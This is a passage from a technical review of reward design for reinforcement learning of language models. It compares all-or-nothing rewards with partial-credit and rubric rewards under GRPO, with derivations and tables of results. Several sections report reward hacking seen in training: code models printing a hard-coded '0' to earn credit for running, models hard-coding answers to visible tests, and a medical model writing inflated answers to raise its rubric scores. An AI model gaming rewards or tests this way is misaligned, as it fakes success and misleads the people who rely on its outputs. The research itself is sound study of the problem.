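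The trainer must also know what a failed output achieved. In instruction following, the separate checks already provide this. In robotics, *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a vision-language model to label each failed attempt with the task it did complete, then checks the label with a separate query. With this method, a real robot arm's success rate rose from 0% to 56% within 160 training attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO.

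Some constraints don't suit relabelling. Deleting the correctness constraint from the running example would teach the model to give wrong answers when nobody has explicitly asked for a right one. Relabelling also gives the model little practice on a constraint it almost never satisfies, because the trainer deletes that constraint from nearly every rewritten instruction.

### Using token entropy when rewards do not differ

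Other methods build advantages from the model's uncertainty. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes two. RL-ZVP uses the entropy at each token to create advantages when all the rewards in a group are the same, and LENS penalises a wrong answer more when the model was more confident in it. These methods need no extra rollouts, but they assume that uncertainty indicates something useful about the answer.

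In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 maths problems for ten steps, then examined failed answers to problems it had not yet solved. Failed answers to problems the model later solved had more of their uncertainty near the beginning. Their method divides the average uncertainty over the first 20% of an answer by the average over the whole answer. When every answer in a group fails, it gives answers with a higher ratio a larger penalty, on the theory that the model can change course more easily where it was uncertain. The method improved pass@256 by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 points on AIME 2025.

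The evidence linking the ratio to later success compares failures on different problems. It doesn't show that, among several failures on one problem, the answer with the highest ratio came closest to passing. If that answer did come closest, the method would penalize the nearest miss most, the reverse of partial credit. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, treat low entropy as a sign of a promising beginning. The two measures differ, so the results don't directly conflict, but neither result justifies using entropy in place of checking the constraints.

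*Beyond Entropy* (2026) tested RL-ZVP on zero-variance groups alone. A rival method that estimates how likely each token is to be correct outperformed it by 3.2% on average. *EP-GRPO* uses a different internal signal, the change in each token's probability relative to a reference model. When every response in a group fails, it penalises tokens that the policy favours more than the reference model does.

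### A fixed reference instead of the group mean

Nie and colleagues use a fixed reference instead of the group's mean reward, which cancels the update when every attempt in the group fails. Each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1, regardless of the other results in the group. For a reward r of 0 or 1, the advantage is 2r − 1.

Pushing down every output in a failed group may seem pointless, but Nie and colleagues prove that it helps on average. If p is the full-pass rate, the average of ∇ log π over failing outputs is −∇p / (1 − p). An advantage of −1 reverses the sign. All G rollouts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ, so the average contribution from all-fail groups is

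(1 − p)ᴳ × ∇p / (1 − p) = (1 − p)ᴳ⁻¹ ∇p = (1/G) ∇[1 − (1 − p)ᴳ].

The expression in square brackets is pass@G, the probability that at least one of G rollouts passes. Making failures less likely shifts probability to other outputs, which raises pass@G on average. In the running example, all-fail groups contribute 0.64∇p of the total average update of 2∇p, or about a third.

The theorem alone doesn't show that the fixed reference is better than GRPO, because GRPO's average update for a single prompt also points along ∇p. In the running example, GRPO's average update is slightly larger, at about 2.4∇p, although all of it comes from mixed groups. Nie and colleagues argue that in a short run, the share of groups producing any update matters more than the average size of the update.

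They tested this by training Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps. The baseline was GRPO's usual advantage, divided by the standard deviation.

| Group size | Advantage | Seeds | Mean accuracy | Range across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Group mean | 7 | 28.4% | 26.5–30.6% |
| 4 | Fixed reference | 7 | 73.8% | 64.6–90.1% |
| 8 | Group mean | 7 | 81.7% | 80.9–82.2% |
| 8 | Fixed reference | 5 | 85.8% | 82.6–93.6% |

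With groups of four, even the worst fixed-reference run scored far above the best baseline run. But doubling the group size to eight raised the baseline by 53 points, so the large gap is specific to very small groups. With groups of eight, the lead was 4.1 points, or 2.2 without the single best run. The experiments with groups of eight used a shorter length limit, so the results for the two group sizes are not exactly comparable.

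Part of the gain may come from making the model produce its existing solutions more reliably. The table's scores come from always choosing the most likely next token, and the untrained model scored only 25.5% that way. With random sampling and a longer limit, the untrained model scored 81.4%, one baseline model from the group-of-four experiments scored 85.3%, and one fixed-reference model scored 93.2%. The fixed-reference model led the baseline by about eight points in this test, compared with 45 points in the table.

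The result also has limited support outside this set-up. A 2-billion-parameter model did not improve. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, the fixed reference with groups of eight averaged 29.3% over three seeds (43.4%, 21.4% and 23.2%), against 32.3% for the baseline. Nie and colleagues did not compare the method with dynamic sampling.

### What happens to near misses

Suppose eight rollouts in the running example meet 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 constraints. The table compares how several remedies treat the best and worst of them.

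| Remedy | Each of the three near misses | The output that meets no constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0 | 0 |
| Dynamic sampling | No update | No update |
| Eight more rollouts, one of which passes | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| Fixed reference | −1 | −1 |
| Early-entropy ranking | Penalty depends on entropy | Penalty depends on entropy |
| Hindsight relabelling | Can count as a success on three constraints | Can count as a success only with every constraint removed |

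Hindsight relabelling is the only one of these remedies that uses information about which constraints an output met. It keeps the reward at 0 or 1 but, like partial credit, requires checking each constraint separately. On the original instruction, it still gives the near misses the same reward as the worst output.

The fixed reference may even push down near misses, which can make full passes less likely too because the two are similar. The theorem guarantees an improvement on average, but any particular group can make the policy worse.

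### When resampling becomes too expensive

The remaining option is to keep sampling until passes appear. With groups of eight, dynamic sampling generates 1.2 times as many rollouts as it keeps when the full-pass rate is 20%. This rises to 2.5 times at the running example's rate of 1 in 16, 13 times at 1%, and 32 times at 1 in 256, the rate with eight constraints.

Generating rollouts often takes more GPU time than any other part of training. It took 83% of the GPU time in the *Rubrics to Tokens* baseline, a 500-step run of a 4-billion-parameter model. If the GPU time for everything else stayed the same, filling every batch with mixed groups would make such a run take about 2.2 times as much GPU time at a full-pass rate of 1 in 16, and about 27 times as much at 1 in 256.

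Resampling works for prompts with full-pass rates down to about 5% if the trainer is willing to generate three times as many rollouts as it keeps, and down to about 1.3% if it is willing to generate ten times as many. It is therefore practical for the running example, but for most compute budgets it takes too many rollouts once the full-pass rate falls to somewhere between 5% and 1%. Capping the number of rollouts doesn't solve the problem, because 32 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one pass in the running example but only a 12% chance with eight constraints.

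## Giving credit for each constraint met

When full passes are too rare for resampling to work, a designer can use partial credit, which rewards the fraction of constraints that an output meets. A group of rollouts then gives a training signal unless all of them meet the same number of constraints.

In the running example, an output meets 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 constraints with probability 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. The chance that all eight rollouts score the same is the sum of the eighth powers of these probabilities, which is about 0.04%, compared with about 60% under the all-or-nothing reward. With eight constraints, the chances are 0.004% and 97%. Partial credit also helps a much weaker policy. If the policy meets each of the four constraints only 10% of the time, 3.4% of groups give no signal under partial credit, compared with 99.9% under the all-or-nothing reward.

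However, partial credit rewards progress on single constraints whether or not that progress leads to outputs that meet them all.

### Weighted sums in rubric training

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging the response to a particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with a judge model checking each criterion. One of their rewards is a weighted form of partial credit. If wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

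r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, whatever the rubric's length. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls have a weight of 0.9, and a response earns that credit by avoiding the mistake.

For example, one question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. Recommending a safe dose is one of the essential criteria. An answer that gets the dose wrong but meets the other six criteria would score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. With equal weights it would score 0.86, so the weighting barely changes the reward for a serious mistake.

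The weights made little difference in training either. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, Gunjal and colleagues got 37.2% after training with the full rubrics, 38.8% without the importance labels, and 34.9% with the essential criteria alone. They got their best results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating, and they warn that fixed weighted sums can be brittle.

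*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks with 10 to 40 criteria each, using the unweighted fraction of criteria met as the reward. With this many criteria, the model may almost never receive an all-or-nothing reward. The fraction of unit tests a program passes is another unweighted partial-credit reward.

### How the two rewards weight each constraint

Partial credit gives each constraint's gradient a weight of 1/K, where K is the number of constraints. The all-or-nothing reward weights it by the probability that the output meets all the others. If the constraints are independent and the policy meets each at the same rate p, that probability is pᴷ⁻¹. The two weights are equal when

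p = K^(−1/(K−1)).

With four constraints, this crossing point is 63%, and it rises to 74% with eight and 85% with twenty. Below the crossing point, partial credit gives the larger gradient, and above it the all-or-nothing reward does. By this argument, partial credit suits a weak policy and the all-or-nothing reward suits a strong one.

GRPO changes the comparison because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The table shows the weights for four constraints before and after that division, assuming large groups.

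| Rate for each constraint | All-or-nothing | Partial credit | All-or-nothing, after division | Partial credit, after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 63% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| 80% | 0.51 | 0.25 | 1.04 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.25 | 1.53 | 1.67 |

After the division, partial credit has the larger weight at every rate below 100%. At 80%, for example, the all-or-nothing gradient is about twice as large, but its standard deviation is about two and a half times as large. In general, the square of the ratio between the two divided weights is

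K pᴷ⁻¹ / (1 + p + p² + … + pᴷ⁻¹).

The denominator has K terms, none smaller than pᴷ⁻¹, so the ratio never exceeds 1. The crossing point therefore matters for methods that skip the division, such as Dr. GRPO, but not for standard GRPO when the rates are equal and independent. Smaller groups increase the advantage of partial credit. In the running example, with groups of eight, the average weight is about 0.91 for partial credit and 0.30 for the all-or-nothing reward.

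The division doesn't change the relative weights each reward gives the constraints on a given prompt. Suppose the policy meets three constraints 90% of the time and the fourth 30% of the time. Partial credit weights all four equally. The all-or-nothing reward gives the hard constraint a weight of 0.73 and each easy one 0.24, because meeting the hard one is three times as likely to complete a full pass.

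The policy also tends to learn a hard constraint more slowly. Suppose it meets one constraint 50% of the time and another 5% of the time, and assume as before that each rate is a logistic function of its own parameter. With partial credit, the gradient for the easy constraint's parameter is about five times as large as the gradient for the hard one's. With the all-or-nothing reward, the hard constraint's gradient is about twice as large as the easy one's, although both are small.

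Shang and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with pairs of constraints. They added the same two constraints to every prompt in a dataset and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only for meeting both. When the model started out noticeably better at one constraint, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it started out about equally good at both, either reward tended to work well.

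Their explanation is that training shifts probability towards outputs that the policy already produces often and that score above average. Outputs that meet only the easy constraint fit both descriptions, so they can crowd out the rarer outputs that meet both constraints. Unequal starting rates don't always cause this problem. In some cases, the model quickly learned both constraints with partial credit even though the all-or-nothing reward failed.

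### Preferring a policy that never passes

If an output can meet every constraint, both rewards have the same ideal policy, one that always passes. They can still rank imperfect policies differently. Compare two policies for the running example's task:

| Policy | Partial-credit reward | Full-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always meets exactly three constraints | 0.75 | 0% |
| Meets all four 40% of the time, and one otherwise | 0.55 | 40% |

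Partial credit can give a higher score to a policy that never produces a usable answer than to one that sometimes does. Suppose an answer must meet four equally weighted constraints to be usable. A policy that always meets exactly three scores 0.75. A policy that meets all four on some attempts and only one on the rest must succeed on more than two thirds of its attempts to score higher. Different weights can fix a particular case but not the general problem. If the weights sum to 1, at least one must be 0.25 or less, so a policy that always misses only that constraint still scores at least 0.75.

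*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how this can happen. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions using GRPO, with groups of eight and a weighted rubric sum as the reward. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed, question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which cover whether the response gets the key decision right for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

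The reward already encouraged this behaviour before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases, adding a mention of a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore leave out its main recommendation and still score higher by mentioning another relevant item.

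Neither changing the weights nor halving the maximum response length helped. Giving credit only when every criterion in a related group was met raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9, even with the criteria's wording unchanged, and slightly raised the score on the detailed criteria. A version with rewritten groups and explicit failure conditions reached 36.8 on the physicians' criteria. Merging everything into a single all-or-nothing group gave 36.9, but in about two thirds of the groups of sampled responses, every response then received the same reward.

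All these scores were well below the untrained model's 54.1. Giving partial credit within each rewritten group scored 36.3, about the same as requiring every criterion in the group. The improvement therefore seems to come from judging related criteria together rather than from strictness. The harm varied by subject. A similar measure fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

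Grouping constraints keeps most of the signal from partial credit. In the running example, a designer could pair correctness with the absence of forbidden content, and length with format, then give 0.5 for each complete pair. Only about 1% of groups of eight responses would have no signal. But the policy that always meets three constraints would still score higher than the one that passes 40% of the time, 0.5 to 0.4, if the second policy meets only one constraint whenever it fails.

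### Equal scores for different failures

Partial credit often gives the same score to outputs that meet different constraints. In the running example, this happens for 21% of pairs of sampled outputs.

Unequal scores can also mislead. *Replay Failures as Successes* points out that a response with a higher score may still be worse on some constraints, so preferring it can teach the model to neglect them. For example, a wrong answer that meets the other three constraints scores higher than a correct one that is too long and badly formatted. In the running example, when two outputs have different scores, the lower-scoring one has a 30% chance of meeting a constraint that the other misses.

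The all-or-nothing reward doesn't distinguish between failures, but in GRPO it directly reinforces only outputs that meet every constraint. Partial credit can reinforce an output that misses a constraint, including the part of the text that caused the miss.

### Comparisons in instruction following

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained the Llama 4 Maverick model with three rewards: an all-or-nothing reward, the fraction of criteria met, and an equal mix of the two. A judge model they had trained on human ratings checked each criterion. The table shows how often the model's responses met every criterion in three kinds of test.

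| Reward | Complex instructions | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompts | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7% | 51.0% | 42.4% | 51.4% |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
| Partial credit | 49.8% | 64.4% | 46.5% | 53.6% |
| Equal mix | 55.7% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 55.7% |

The all-or-nothing reward did best on average, but partial credit led by eight points on instructions carried over from earlier turns. It also left the model worse at complex instructions than before training. The reported average for the equal mix appears to be wrong, because its three scores average 52.8%. With that correction, the mix did slightly worse than partial credit alone, so the results don't show a steady improvement as the reward becomes stricter.

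He and colleagues suggest that the all-or-nothing reward pushes the model to meet every criterion, which is also what the test measures. They also suggest that the judge's mistakes on individual criteria may make partial credit noisier. This second explanation is less convincing, because a single wrong verdict can flip an all-or-nothing reward but, with seven criteria, changes the fraction counted as met by only one seventh.

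*Rubrics to Tokens* compared the two rewards on three smaller models, training each for 500 steps with groups of eight. The table shows the full-pass rate under the all-or-nothing reward minus the rate under partial credit, in percentage points. It also shows how often each model met individual criteria on AdvancedIF before training.

| Model | Starting rate per criterion | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | AdvancedIF |
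|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 79.2% | −1.3 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | +1.1 | +3.7 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 72.0% | +8.0 | +0.3 | +9.9 | −1.0 |

The all-or-nothing reward won nine of twelve comparisons when MulDimIF is included, which the earlier count of seven wins in nine left out. The results for Qwen3-4B were mixed, with small differences on every benchmark. The two largest gaps came from Llama3.2-3B, whose training became unstable under partial credit. The share of successful rollouts dropped sharply, while the randomness of the model's outputs and its distance from the reference model rose quickly. After training, it scored 68.2% on IFEval, down from 70.6% before.

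*Rubrics to Tokens* attributes the instability to partial credit giving the same score to different failures. But in *Replay Failures as Successes*, partial credit raised the same Llama model's IFEval score from 71.2% to 79.1%. On the three benchmarks that both papers used, partial credit outperformed the all-or-nothing reward in all nine comparisons in *Replay Failures as Successes*, by 0.5 to 2.8 points, while the all-or-nothing reward did better in seven of the nine in *Rubrics to Tokens*. The papers used different training algorithms, software and versions of the judge model, any of which could have affected which reward did better.

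### Testing the crossing argument

The training data in both papers averages 7.2 constraints per prompt. If each constraint is met at the same rate, independently of the others, the crossing point is about 73%. Judging by the starting rates on AdvancedIF, Qwen3-4B was above that point and the other two models were just below it, so the all-or-nothing reward should have helped Qwen3-4B most and made little difference to the others. In *Rubrics to Tokens*, the average lead of the all-or-nothing reward was 0.1 points for Qwen3-4B, 2.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.3 for Llama3.2-3B. This is roughly the opposite of the prediction, though the Llama figure reflects the unstable run.

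The assumption of equal and independent rates also fits poorly. Under it, the per-criterion rates imply full-pass rates on AdvancedIF of about 17%, 8% and 8%, but the models achieved 44.3%, 29.5% and 33.4%. Multiplying the individual rates underestimates the number of full passes on other instruction-following benchmarks too.

A more direct comparison uses the full-pass rate. An output that meets every criterion also meets all but one of them, so the all-or-nothing reward's weight is at least the full-pass rate. For all three models, that rate is well above partial credit's weight of about 14%. The same is true of Llama 4 Maverick, whose starting full-pass rates were 42% to 61% on tests that averaged six to ten criteria. The comparison therefore favours the all-or-nothing reward for all four models, which is consistent with the overall results in *AdvancedIF* and *Rubrics to Tokens* but not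 with those in *Replay Failures as Successes*.

This test is only approximate. The rates come from test prompts, and the same three smaller models met only 24% to 33% of individual constraints on IFBench. The averages also include prompts that a model almost never passes, where partial credit still has the larger gradient. With GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation can remove the all-or-nothing reward's advantage. The crossing point helps explain how the rewards behave, but it doesn't reliably predict which will train the better model.

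### Assigning credit to the relevant words

Knowing which words affect each constraint gives the trainer more information than a single score. For example, if an answer contains one forbidden sentence, the trainer can penalise that sentence more than the rest.

*Rubrics to Tokens* trains a second model, called a discriminator, to estimate how relevant each token is to each constraint. The method then works as follows:

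1. For each constraint, every token receives its relevance score, with a positive sign if the response meets the constraint and a negative sign if it does not.
2. The trainer subtracts the average of these values over the response and divides by their standard deviation.
3. It averages the results across constraints, multiplies them by 0.5 and adds them to the usual GRPO advantage for the whole response.

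With this method, two responses with the same partial-credit score can produce different updates. The method improved the full-pass rate in all 24 comparisons across three models, four benchmarks and both rewards. The average gain was 3.2 points with partial credit and 1.8 points with the all-or-nothing reward. Part of the larger gain came from Llama3.2-3B, which trained stably under partial credit with this method.

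The discriminator's accuracy matters. Qwen3-4B scored 70.4% on IFEval with random token weights and the all-or-nothing reward, 83.0% with the ordinary all-or-nothing reward, and 85.2% with the trained discriminator. Running the discriminator added 8.5% to the GPU time, not counting its training on about 63,000 labelled examples.

The method helps most when a constraint depends on a specific part of the response. A length limit applies to the whole response, so every token is about equally relevant, and subtracting the average leaves almost no difference between tokens. For constraints like this, the model still learns mainly from the score for the whole response.

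## Checking whether partial credit leads to full success

Code generation is a good place to test partial credit because a programming problem usually comes with unit tests, often dozens of them. Each test is a constraint that a computer can check exactly, by running the program on one input and comparing the output with the right answer. The partial-credit reward is the pass rate, the fraction of tests the program passes. Users need programs that pass every test, so the pass rate is a useful reward only if training on it also increases the fraction of programs that do.

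### A controlled comparison

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models with each reward and kept everything else the same. They used GRPO for all three models and also used RLOO for one. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group, without dividing by the standard deviation. Each run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. The training set had 3,521 problems and the test set 403.

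| Model | Algorithm | pass@1, all-or-nothing | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, all-or-nothing | pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

The pass@1 scores are almost equal in three of the four settings, but Qwen3-4B scores 2.2 points lower with the pass rate. The pass@16 scores are about two points lower with the pass rate in every setting.

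Chance could explain the pass@16 gap in any one setting. In the first row, 15 test problems were solved only by the all-or-nothing model and 8 only by the pass-rate model. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. The all-or-nothing model did better in all four settings, which makes a real loss from partial credit more likely, but the settings share test problems and the table has only one result for each. The evidence that partial credit failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

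Partial credit sped up early training. With GRPO, the pass-rate model was clearly ahead in the early steps, but its lead then shrank. With RLOO, the early lead was much smaller. Someone who stopped the GRPO runs early would have picked the pass rate as the better reward.

The first model also learned to solve nearly the same problems with either reward. On the training set, it solved 2,650 problems after both kinds of training, 774 after neither, and 97 after only one. Those 97 split almost evenly, 52 to 45. If partial credit had helped the model solve problems that were too hard to learn with the all-or-nothing reward, the split would have clearly favored partial credit.

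Li and colleagues tried two variants on the same model. The first gave harder tests more weight, judging difficulty by the pass rates of three models, including the one being trained. It reached 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16. The second used the pass rate as the reward for the first 256 steps and the all-or-nothing reward for the remaining 512. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, about the same as using the all-or-nothing reward throughout, so the faster start brought no lasting gain.

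The pass rate produced many partial scores, so a lack of signal doesn't explain these results. Among groups whose rewards differed at all, 77.5% had three or more distinct values, and 47.2% of the rollouts in those groups scored strictly between 0 and 1. If tests for the same problem had tended to pass or fail together, the pass rate would have been almost pass-fail.

### Measuring the direction of an update

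Li and colleagues then tested whether the extra updates pointed towards correct programs. Their probe works as follows:

1. Take an early checkpoint from a GRPO run with the pass-rate reward, and choose problems on which none of the 16 rollouts passes every test.
2. Ask a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, for a program that does pass every test. Keep the problem only if it finds one. This left 392 problems.
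3. Record the log-probability that the checkpoint gives to the correct program.
4. Compute the advantages of the 16 rollouts and make one small update.
5. Record the log-probability again. If it has risen, the update moved the model towards that program.

A first-order approximation shows what the probe measures. Write y* for the correct program, Aᵢ for the advantage of rollout yᵢ and η for the step size. The change in log-probability is about

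Δ ≈ η Σ Aᵢ sᵢ, where sᵢ = ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) · ∇ log π(y* | x).

The number sᵢ is large when making rollout i more likely also makes the correct program more likely. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, so Δ is proportional to the covariance between advantage and sᵢ. Δ is positive only if rollouts that pass more tests also tend to have a larger sᵢ.

In the 392 groups, most of the changes were close to zero. The all-or-nothing reward would have produced no change, because all 16 rewards were the same. As a control, the researchers added a reworded copy of the correct program to each group and gave it a reward of 1. The log-probability of the original program then rose noticeably under both rewards, so the probe can detect progress when a group contains a full pass.

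When the updates were applied one rollout at a time in a random sample of 20 problems, many groups had some updates that made the correct program more likely and others that made it less likely, which is why the total was so small.

To find out what separated them, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one. Some failed programs were fixable, meaning they took the right approach but had a bug. Others took a wrong approach, such as a different algorithm, a trick that fits the tests, or a method that is too slow. Both kinds appeared on 318 of the 392 problems. On 116 of those 318 (36.5%), the best wrong-approach program passed more tests than the best fixable one. On 225 of the 392 (57.4%), at least one wrong-approach program had a positive advantage while a fixable one had a negative advantage.

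In one example, the task was to compute, for each cell of a grid, the product of all the other cells modulo 12,345. A brute-force program that multiplied everything into one enormous integer passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program was closer to the right method but had a logical error and passed fewer tests. The pass-rate reward reinforced the brute-force program and penalised the other one.

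The 36.5% figure is more robust than the 57.4% figure. When the researchers varied the judge's instructions and also tried GPT-5.4 as the judge, the first figure stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%, while the second ranged from 21.5% to 57.5%. The original instructions included each program's pass rate. Hiding it reduced the second figure to 41.9% with the original judge, and the figure never exceeded 26.6% with GPT-5.4.

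On roughly two thirds of the problems with both kinds of failure, the best fixable program scored at least as well as the best program with a wrong approach. The pass rate therefore carries some information about which failures are close to success, but it misranks them often enough to weaken the update. The probe follows only one correct program per problem through one update, so it could miss progress towards a different solution or gains that build up over many steps. Such gains would have shown up in the training runs, but none did.

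### Why a small partial reward is not small under GRPO

A designer worried about rewarding wrong programs may make the partial reward small, say 0.2 compared with 1 for a full pass. Under GRPO, making it small has no effect in the groups where partial credit matters most.

Suppose one rollout in a group of eight receives a reward r and the other seven receive 0. Then

mean = r/8,

standard deviation = √(r²/8 − r²/64) = r√7/8,

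advantage = (r − r/8) / (r√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65.

The r cancels, so a lone reward of 0.2, or even 0.001, has the same advantage as a lone reward of 1. Similarly, *ViRA* (2026) proves that a single penalised rollout among N has an advantage of −√(N − 1), however small the penalty.

The size of the partial reward matters only when the group also contains a full pass. With rewards of 1, 0.2 and six zeros, the advantages are 2.59, 0.15 and −0.46, as the designer intended. But such groups are rare when the model seldom succeeds. Suppose 1% of programs pass every test, 30% run but give a wrong answer and earn 0.2, and 69% crash and earn nothing. In 87% of groups of eight, no program passes and some but not all of them run. In those groups, the update depends only on whether a program runs, and it is as large as if running earned a reward of 1.

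The same happens with pass rates. If seven programs pass 90 tests out of 100 and the eighth passes 91, the eighth has an advantage of 2.65. With pass-fail rewards, the standard deviation of a mixed group of eight is between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the relative size of updates by a factor of at most 1.51. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, proves that fractional rewards have no such limit. When the reward is the share of 40 people who chose an item, one person's choice can count as much as a unanimous one.

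Methods that don't divide by the group's standard deviation preserve the relative sizes of the rewards the designer chose. In Dr. GRPO, a reward of 0.2 has an advantage of 0.175 when it is the only nonzero reward in its group, compared with 0.875 for a full pass in the same position. Li and colleagues suggest that this may also be why the early lead of the pass rate was smaller with RLOO.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the effect directly by training agents on household tasks in a text-based simulator, with a small bonus for correctly predicting their next observation. The largest advantages were about the same size with bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. All three runs ended with a success rate of 1% or less, although the agents became very good at prediction. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level reached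 without the bonus. The bonus wasn't credit for meeting constraints, but the same algebra applies to any small reward added to a rare large one.

### Rewarding programs for running

Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Agnostics* when they trained models to write less common programming languages. They used GRPO with advantages divided by the standard deviation, groups of 32 and no KL penalty. In two runs, a 4-billion-parameter model learning Lua received 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for a program that finished without an error but gave a wrong answer. If one program in a group receives 0.2 and the other 31 receive 0, its advantage is √31, or about 5.57, the same as if it had passed every test.

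The reward from partial credit rose clearly faster than the reward from full success. Many of the outputs the researchers inspected were presented as a "draft" and ignored the problem, for instance by printing a hard-coded "0". Such a program runs without error, so it earns the partial credit of 0.2.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench problems in Lua | Held-out Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 23.00% | 24.76% |
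| With 0.2 for running, first run | 18.57% | 13.33% |
| With 0.2 for running, second run | 20.16% | 15.62% |

The first column overstates the damage from partial credit. Two more all-or-nothing runs with the same settings scored 19.87% and 21.58% on LiveCodeBench, so the second partial-credit run falls within the normal range for all-or-nothing runs. The drop of 9 to 11 points on the held-out problems is much larger, though that set has only 105 problems. The partial-credit models still beat the untrained model's 11% on LiveCodeBench, so the exploit slowed learning but didn't stop it.

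Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the tests shown in the prompt, but models tended to hard-code the answers to those tests. They went back to the all-or-nothing reward, which worked even when passes were rare. In Fortran, only 0.09% of the untrained model's attempts at the training problems passed. If every problem had that pass rate, fewer than 3% of groups of 32 attempts would contain a pass. Training still raised the model's score on the Fortran benchmark from about 0 to 15%. A low average pass rate can include a few easier problems that the model sometimes solves, and these can be enough for it to start learning.

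Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, report an apparently opposite result from a small pilot with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Their reward rises in stages: 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing anything, and up to 1 depending on the share of tests the program passes. Rewarding printed output is reasonable because about a quarter of failures in their benchmark of existing models were programs that printed nothing, and some of these lacked only a print statement. Only one of the four models they compared produced a program that passed any test, and it was trained with the staged reward.

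That success was one program out of 20, and it needed to pass only one test to count. The successful model also had more training than the others because it continued from an earlier reinforcement learning run. The authors leave a comparison between pass-fail and partial rewards to future work. Training used PPO, an older algorithm with a critic, so the GRPO calculation doesn't apply directly. But the staged reward gives 0.6 to a program that prints "0" for every question, which is the shortcut the Lua models learned. The pilot is too small to count against Li and colleagues' findings.

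### Graded rewards that did better

The strongest evidence for partial credit in code comes from Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-2507, to solve programming problems and improve its own earlier attempts, using GRPO with groups of eight. They compared three rewards on the same data. The program runs through K tests in order, and k is the number it passes before its first failure. The linear reward is k/K, the squared reward is (k/K)², and the pass-or-fail reward is 1 only when k = K.

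| Reward | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.65% | 55.21% |
| Pass-or-fail | 64.22% | 55.36% |
| Linear | 68.23% | 59.86% |
| Squared | 70.40% | 61.57% |

These are single-attempt scores. The order was the same when the model could revise its answer up to 16 times.

Squaring the fraction of tests passed makes the last tests worth more than the first. Going from 80% to 100% adds 0.36 to the reward, while going from 0 to 20% adds only 0.04. In a group where one program passes every test, two pass half and five score 0, squaring lowers the advantage of the two half-passing programs from 0.71 to 0.19 and raises that of the full pass from 2.12 to 2.50. If one program passes some of the tests and the rest score 0, squaring leaves the advantages unchanged, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the change in scale.

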